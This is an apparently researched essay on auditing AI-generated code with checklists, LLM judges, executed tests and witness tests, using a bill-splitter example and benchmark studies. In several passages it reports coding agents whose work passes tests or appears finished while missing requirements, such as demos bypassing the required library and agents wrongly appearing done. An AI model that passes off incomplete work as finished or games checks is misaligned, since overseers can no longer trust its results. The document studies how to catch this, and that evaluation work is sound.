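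In *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, Faros AI examined 152 failed patches that had scored above the average for passing ones. An LLM with access to the official fix and the test results sorted them into categories. The last column is an interpretation of Faros AI's categories.

| What the LLM found | Share of the 152 patches | Does the patch work as delivered? |
|---|---|---|
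| Mostly the right fix, but something incidental breaks it | 47% | No |
| A valid design that differs from the official fix | 23% | Probably |
| Broken imports, junk files and similar defects | 12% | No |
| Unfinished or placeholder code | 9% | No |
| The requested change works, but older features break | 7% | Only in part |
| The checklist itself was faulty | 1% | Unclear |

Faros AI considers about three-quarters of these high scores justified, since a near miss is better than an empty patch. That is reasonable for comparing models, but for someone who wants to use the code, probably only the 23% with a valid alternative design were failed by mistake. OpenAI's own audit supports the idea that such cases exist. It estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks have quality problems, most often tests that are too strict.

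These near misses also complicate the claim about style. *The effort halo* reports that patches with only a mechanical fault made up about 1% of the high-scoring failures, but that figure comes from SWE-bench Verified. Near misses were common on SWE-bench Pro, so they could account for more of the high scores there.

### Independent evidence on checklists for patches

Raghavendra and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had better results with a similar method. Among patches written by the small model Qwen3-32B, those that passed their tests mostly scored between 0.85 and 1.0. Scores for failing patches varied widely, with many around 0.4 to 0.5. The ROC-AUC was 0.886, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

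The failing patches in Faros AI's test came mainly from much stronger models, whose mistakes probably look more like working code. That may explain most of the difference between the two studies. Even with the weaker model, choosing the top-scoring attempt out of 16 solved 40.6% of the tasks, while choosing a working attempt whenever there was one would have solved 51.4%. So in about one-fifth of the tasks with at least one working attempt, a failing attempt scored highest on the checklist.

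A checklist will give broken code a good score if many of its items are about leaving the rest of the project intact, such as not weakening its tests. Failing patches did well on these items, though they lost points on items about the requirements and about unnecessary edits.

Raghavendra and colleagues also examined patches that passed their tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 rated 54% of the checklist's objections as useful, such as objections that a patch had missed the root cause of the bug. It judged the other 46% redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful. A low score for a patch that passes its tests is therefore worth investigating, but is only slightly more likely than not to point to a real problem.

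A more explicit checklist doesn't guarantee a reliable judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests whether judges detect when an agent wrongly appears to have finished its task. In one benchmark, the prompt stated that an agent that had only read data could not have completed a task that required changing it. GPT-4o's ROC-AUC rose from 0.394 to 0.537, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result suggests that even a checklist item that specifies the exact evidence to look for needs testing.

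### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

The judge's error rates, if known, can be used to estimate how many checklist items a batch of programs really meets. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly met items that the judge marks as met, or 1 minus the false-fail rate. *Specificity* is the share of truly unmet items that the judge marks as not met, or 1 minus the false-pass rate.

The rates from Singapore were a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%. If programs truly meet 100 of 200 items, a judge with those rates would mark 96 of the 100 met items as met, along with 75 of the 100 unmet ones. The judge would therefore mark 171 items (85.5%) as met, but only 96 of those 171 (56%) really would be. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from feedback on students' programs, and a judge with a code checklist could do much better or worse.

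If *g* is the true share of met items and *p* is the share that the judge marks as met, then:

*p* = *g* × sensitivity + (1 − *g*) × (1 − specificity)

Jain and colleagues base their own correction on this equation. Solving it for *g* gives:

*g* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.855 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.105/0.21 = 0.50, the true share.

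The next table applies the same arithmetic to error rates from three sources, again assuming that half of the items are truly met. The last column shows how much the corrected share changes when the observed share changes by one percentage point.

| Source of the error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Marked as met | Share of those truly met | Effect of one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges of student feedback | 96% | 25% | 85.5% | 56% | 4.8 points |
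| GPT-4-turbo on Java | 72% | 50% | 61.0% | 59% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4-turbo on Python | 46% | 65% | 40.5% | 57% | 9.1 points |
| Farrag's six judges, corrected labels | 96.3% | 99.0% | 48.7% | 99% | 1.0 points |

The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the judge then passes unmet items almost as often as met ones. With the Singapore rates, programs that met nothing would still score 75%, and perfect ones would score 96%. The formula has to stretch this 21-point range to the full scale, which also magnifies random differences. If the sum is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, and the score contains no information about the programs.

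Even with 1,000 independent items, chance alone would give the corrected 50% a 95% interval of about 40 to 60%. Errors in the measured rates add to this uncertainty. If someone estimated the specificity at 20% instead of 25%, the corrected share would fall from 50% to 34%. An observed share of 98% would give a corrected share of 110%, which is impossible.

The correction is therefore no use for a single copy of the splitter. With ten items, one changed verdict would move the result by 48 points. The formula also can't show which verdicts are wrong, so it wouldn't help anyone find the faulty division.

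It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on new work as on the work used to measure that rate. Self-preference breaks this assumption, and the effort halo would too. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's errors can depend on the version of the agent it grades. But the assumption held well enough for Jain and colleagues, who combined all 14 judges with human labels of feedback from five models to estimate how much of another model's feedback was valid. Their largest error was 1.2 percentage points, though the labelling took about 200 hours.

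For code, tests can provide many of the labels. A team could take checklist items about behaviour on specific inputs, run the programs on those inputs, and compare the results with the judge's verdicts, separately for each coding agent. The sample should include mistakes that the agents actually make. A judge tested only on randomly planted bugs may appear to have a much higher specificity than it would on a program like the splitter.

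## What running the program adds to a checklist audit

A judge that reads the splitter's code may pass the faulty division, but a single run exposes it. The test needs one payer and three participants:

```
paid_by,amount,currency,participants
Ana,90,EUR,Ana;Ben;Chloe
```

The splitter charges Ben and Chloe 90 euros each instead of 30. An evaluator can add a run like this to a checklist audit in three ways.

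A *gate* is a condition that a program must meet before it gets any credit. For the splitter, the gate could require the program to start and give the right answer for Ana's dinner. The splitter would then fail the gate and score 0, however good its help text is, and so would the version that doesn't start. Gates suit faults that make a program useless, but they are too harsh for small ones, such as a share that is wrong by a cent.

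A *behavioural item* states what the program should do with a specific input, like the earlier item about what Ben owes Ana for the dinner. A script compares the output with the expected answer. With equal weights, if the splitter fails that item and passes the other nine, it scores 0.90.

An *executing judge* is a judge agent that runs the program and has to show the command, input and output with each verdict. It can work out how to start an unfamiliar program, but it also chooses the inputs. If it tries only the fuller file, in which all three friends paid for something, it has real output to support a wrong verdict. Naming the input in the checklist item prevents this, and the judge can still work out which command to type.

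### An audit that ran the programs

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) used all of these methods in some form. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, rewrote ten Linux programs in C from their manuals. The programs included `grep`, which searches text, `less`, which displays it page by page, and `make`, which builds software from a file of instructions.

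An agent turned each manual into a checklist with one item per documented behaviour, and then turned the items into tests. After other agents had written the program, an auditing agent started with a clean context, without the coding agents' conversation. It read the source code, built the program, ran it and compared it with the manual and the checklist. A program counted as complete only if it built cleanly, passed all the tests, accounted for every checklist item and got the auditor's approval. Agents could leave out only items that did not apply to the operating system.

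Even this procedure missed large gaps. `make` passed all the agent-written tests and went through more than 20 audits, but it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they used it on the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and repairs took about another week. `less` accepted eleven options that had no effect. Four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed missed this, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. A test that runs the splitter with `--json` and checks only that it doesn't crash would have the same weakness.

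The checklist and most of the tests came from an agent's reading of the same manual, so a misunderstanding could affect both. A clean context keeps the auditor from picking up the coding agents' assumptions, but it doesn't provide better test inputs. The Linux kernel provided better ones because its build files use far more of `make`'s features than the agents had thought to test.

The auditors also reported faults that did not exist. One decided that `grep` should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual says a negative number means no limit. An agent made the change, and the next audit reversed it.

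Fuzz testing feeds a program random input and looks for crashes and hangs. Shafique and colleagues used it to find 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human-written originals and five in the agents' finished versions. But fuzz testing doesn't check whether the output is right, and a program can avoid crashes by doing less. The agents' version of `tnftp`, a file transfer program, avoided one crash because it ignores the user's language settings, which also makes it silently discard accented letters that people type at its prompt.

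### What reading finds and running misses

Reading code and running it can also be compared directly. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReAgent, an auditor for research reports written by AI agents that also wrote the code. Its static part reads the code to check whether it does what the report describes, and its dynamic part runs the code to check whether it produces the reported numbers. The researchers determined the correct answers for 96 projects themselves, with models suggesting possible problems, and compared ReAgent with two other auditors. All three used GPT-5.4.

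| Auditor | Correct on whether the code matches the description | Correct on whether a run supports the numbers | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit (reads only) | 31.3% | – | – |
| Codex (reads and runs) | 41.7% | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| ReAgent (reads and runs) | 78.1% | 90.6% | 70.8% |

Static-Audit flagged all 28 projects whose code didn't match the report but, judging by the figures, also flagged 66 of the 68 sound ones. ReAgent found 23 of the 28 mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 sound projects. Its accuracy was 78.1%, only modestly better than the 70.8% an auditor would get by never flagging anything.

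The two columns measure different things, so the higher percentages for running the code don't show that it is better than reading it. In 33 projects, the code reproduced the reported numbers, but in eight of those it did not do what the report described. An audit that only ran the code would have approved all eight, while ReAgent's static part caught seven. One report in the study credited an improvement to a particular method when the code used another. Similarly, some of Ma and colleagues' Fluent UI demos passed every test while bypassing the library they were supposed to use. A checklist therefore still needs items that a judge settles by reading the code, such as "the function that works out the shares does not print anything".

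A run can also fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent could obtain only 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so the full experiment couldn't run. Shen and colleagues label such a case "blocked" to distinguish it from a genuine mismatch. A judge of the splitter needs the same option. If the grading machine has no internet connection and can't install a package the splitter needs, the item is untested, and marking it as not met would be a mistake.

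A judge may have to make small repairs before it can run a program. ReAgent can correct file paths and settings but must not change the method. Likewise, a judge could correct the path to the splitter's input file, but if it also corrected the division, it would be grading its own work.

### Auditing the logs of earlier runs

Some programs take too much computing time to run again. In RECLAIM, reproducing a paper's result can take up to an estimated 96 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Salunkhe and colleagues' auditor therefore traces the reported numbers through logs and saved files instead of repeating the experiment. It has to record every violation in a fixed format, and ordinary code then applies the penalty, so the auditor can't flag a copied number as serious and still give the run a good score.

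The auditor confirmed 73 of 400 attempted reproductions. Three people also graded the 396 attempts that had started, without seeing the auditor's scores. Comparing their grades with the auditor's gave the F1 of 0.82 mentioned earlier. Only one person graded each attempt, so the comparison doesn't show how often people would have disagreed with each other.

This method works for a claim about a particular run, such as "the model reached 79% accuracy", but less well for a claim about every input. An auditor could trace each of the splitter's test results to a real run, check the arithmetic and find nothing wrong, because the log contains no run with a person who didn't pay for anything. The method also depends on genuine logs, and the Hearsay audit found no agent framework whose logs an outsider could verify.

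### Turning written rules into executable checks

A script can check some checklist items without running the submission, by reading its files or the record of the agent's work. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned 823 rules from the contributor guides of 12 open-source projects into such scripts, which Claude Opus 5 wrote. One part of each script finds everything the rule applies to, such as every commit (a saved set of changes), and another checks whether each one complies.

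The researchers rejected using an LLM judge because it could give the same work a different verdict the second time, and the results would depend on the judging model's biases. They used scripts instead, which always give the same work the same verdict and grade a whole run in about a fifth of a second. Coding agents that had to look up the rules for themselves broke 43.1% of the rules that applied.

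A check may implement the wrong rule, which a careful reader can notice. For example, the Django project wants commit messages in the past tense ("Added"), so a check that requires "Add" is wrong. A check can also implement the right rule incorrectly, which is much harder to see by reading. Suppose a script for Ana's dinner looks for the characters "30" on the line about Ben's debt. The script would also accept "Ben owes Ana 130", and running it on a program that prints that line would reveal the mistake.

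Dang and colleagues ran every check on small examples with known answers. Of the 823 checks, 767 have an example that follows the rule, one that breaks it and one to which it doesn't apply. Most of the others can't produce all three results, for instance because they need evidence that the agent's run doesn't contain.

Two software engineers then audited 150 of the checks without seeing each other's answers or an earlier review by a model. They accepted 87.2%, adjusted for the number of checks in each project, so about one check in eight probably has a fault, most often because it applies a rule too widely. All 150 had passed their own examples, but the same model wrote both the checks and the examples and may have made the same mistake in both.

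Nearly two-thirds of the checks are approximations, which can be good enough if somebody measures how often they are wrong. For example, the check for Django's past-tense rule accepts a verb that ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms. It agreed with a reader on 99.6% of 3,661 commits.

### Faults that the official tests missed

Running a program on a fixed set of tests can leave serious faults undetected. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to look for faults in 4,487 submissions that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. The agent found that 1,545 of them (34.4%) violated a task requirement. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate across all 8,862 submissions, including those that had already failed, from 50.6% to 33.2%.

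The agent begins with a checklist of the task's requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover. If the agent suspects a fault, it has to prove the fault with a *witness test*, which must check something the task requires, pass on the benchmark's reference solution and fail on the submission. A second agent then decides from the task description alone whether the task requires the behaviour being tested. A witness test is much stronger evidence than a judge's remark that some code looks wrong, because anyone can run the test again.

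One task was to make Navidrome, a music server, save the locations of album artwork, which required a new database column. The official test checks only that the program finds `cover.jpg` in a folder. A submission from GPT-5.6 Sol finds the file but never creates the column, so it has nowhere to save the location. The witness test sets up the database and checks for the column, which is missing.

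Another submission, for the book catalogue Open Library, was supposed to count the notes it could not move because of a conflict. It always reports one, and it passes the official test because that test has only one conflict. With two conflicts, the count is wrong. Yao and colleagues point out that the task description mentions "one failure", so the model may have misread the task rather than tried to cheat.

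The share of faulty submissions was 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% for SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% for DeepSWE, which uses new tests written specifically to avoid such gaps. DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the faulty submissions, so the overall figure of 34.4% is a poor estimate for other benchmarks. The audit covers only submissions that passed the official tests, so it can't identify good code that those tests wrongly rejected.

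Some tasks are too vague for a witness test to settle whether the code is correct. In one DeepSWE task, a flag shows whether a text window is following the newest line, but the description doesn't define the flag for a window with automatic scrolling turned off. All 30 submissions handled that case one way and the reference solution handled it another. Yao and colleagues don't count a failure if the task never states the requirement and more than half of the models miss it. This rule is sensible, but it could also excuse a real fault that most models share. The splitter task has a similar gap because it doesn't say who pays the cent left over when three people share 100 euros. A test that requires Ana to pay it would reject good programs.

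Reusing witness tests makes the audit cheaper but less reliable. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues audited a few submissions per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. This caught 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had rejected, at about 15% of the cost. But the full audit had rejected only about half of the submissions that the cheaper version rejected, a difference they attribute mainly to vague tasks.

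### Deciding whether a change is fit to merge

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) combines gates with a weighted checklist. The maintainers who write each task mark a criterion as blocking if they would refuse to merge a change that failed it. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores 0. Any other change scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

The methods largely follow the first version of the benchmark, which Lu and colleagues describe. The table shows them applied to a change meant to fix the splitter's division.

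| What the evaluator checks | How | Example for the splitter |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Run hidden tests | Ben owes Ana 30 euros for the dinner |
| Existing features | Run a command that must finish without an error | The splitter's old tests still pass |
| The agent's new tests | Run them on the old code, where they must fail | A test with Ana's dinner fails on the old splitter, as it should |
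| Scope | Limit which files and how many lines may change | The change leaves the help text alone |
| Code quality | An LLM reads the change | The new code is readable and follows the project's style |

The requirement that new tests fail on the old code is particularly useful. A test with the fuller file doesn't meet it, because the old splitter passes that test too. For open-ended tasks, an LLM can also adapt the hidden tests to the names each submission uses, for example when the main function is called `split` in one splitter and `settle` in another.

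Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more emphasis on thoroughness, which covers requirements that an agent should infer, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs. If the splitter's JSON output calculated the shares separately and made the same mistake, a thorough agent would fix it in both places.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the October 2026 launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3 fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new tasks also require larger changes, so the stricter criteria probably explain only part of these drops.

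A wrong blocking criterion can reduce a good submission's score to zero. To find such mistakes, Lu and colleagues had each task's author write a deliberately bad solution designed to pass and a valid one that differs from the reference. Each author also wrote four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. Anyone can run a smaller version of this check before grading. For the splitter, the faulty program should fail, and a correct program with differently worded output should pass.

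### Checking a judge where tests exist

When programs have no hidden tests, an evaluator may have to rely on a judge that only reads the code. False-pass rates for such judges range from about 1% to well over half, so it makes sense to try the judge first on programs that do have tests, come from the same coding agents, and are of about the same size and kind. The evaluator sets the checklist, the prompt and the passing score in advance, and doesn't show the judge the test results.

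Suppose a team tries this with 200 submissions and counts a checklist score of 0.9 or more as a pass.

| | Passed the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 110 | 12 |
| Judge failed it | 10 | 68 |

The judge passed 12 of the 80 faulty submissions, a false-pass rate of 15% (95% interval about 9 to 24%). Those 12 make up 10% of the 122 submissions it passed. The 10% figure depends on the share of submissions that work, which is 60% here. If only 40% worked in the new project and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 20% of the submissions it passed would be faulty.

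A perfect result on a small sample is weak evidence. If the judge passes none of 30 faulty programs, its true false-pass rate could still be almost 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 faulty programs without a false pass.

The hidden tests can also be wrong, so someone should examine the submissions on which the judge and the tests disagree. They should also examine a few submissions that passed both, since both may have missed the same fault.

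A team can also estimate how often an LLM judge fails good code by including work already known to be good, even in a project without hidden tests. METR checked its human reviewers this way, using 47 merged changes.

The judge may still do worse on the new programs. To find out, the team can pick 20 at random from the new programs the judge has passed, write one or two inputs for each from its specification, and run the programs on those inputs. If several fail, the judge is not accurate enough for that project. The team should repeat the check whenever it changes the judge or the coding agent.
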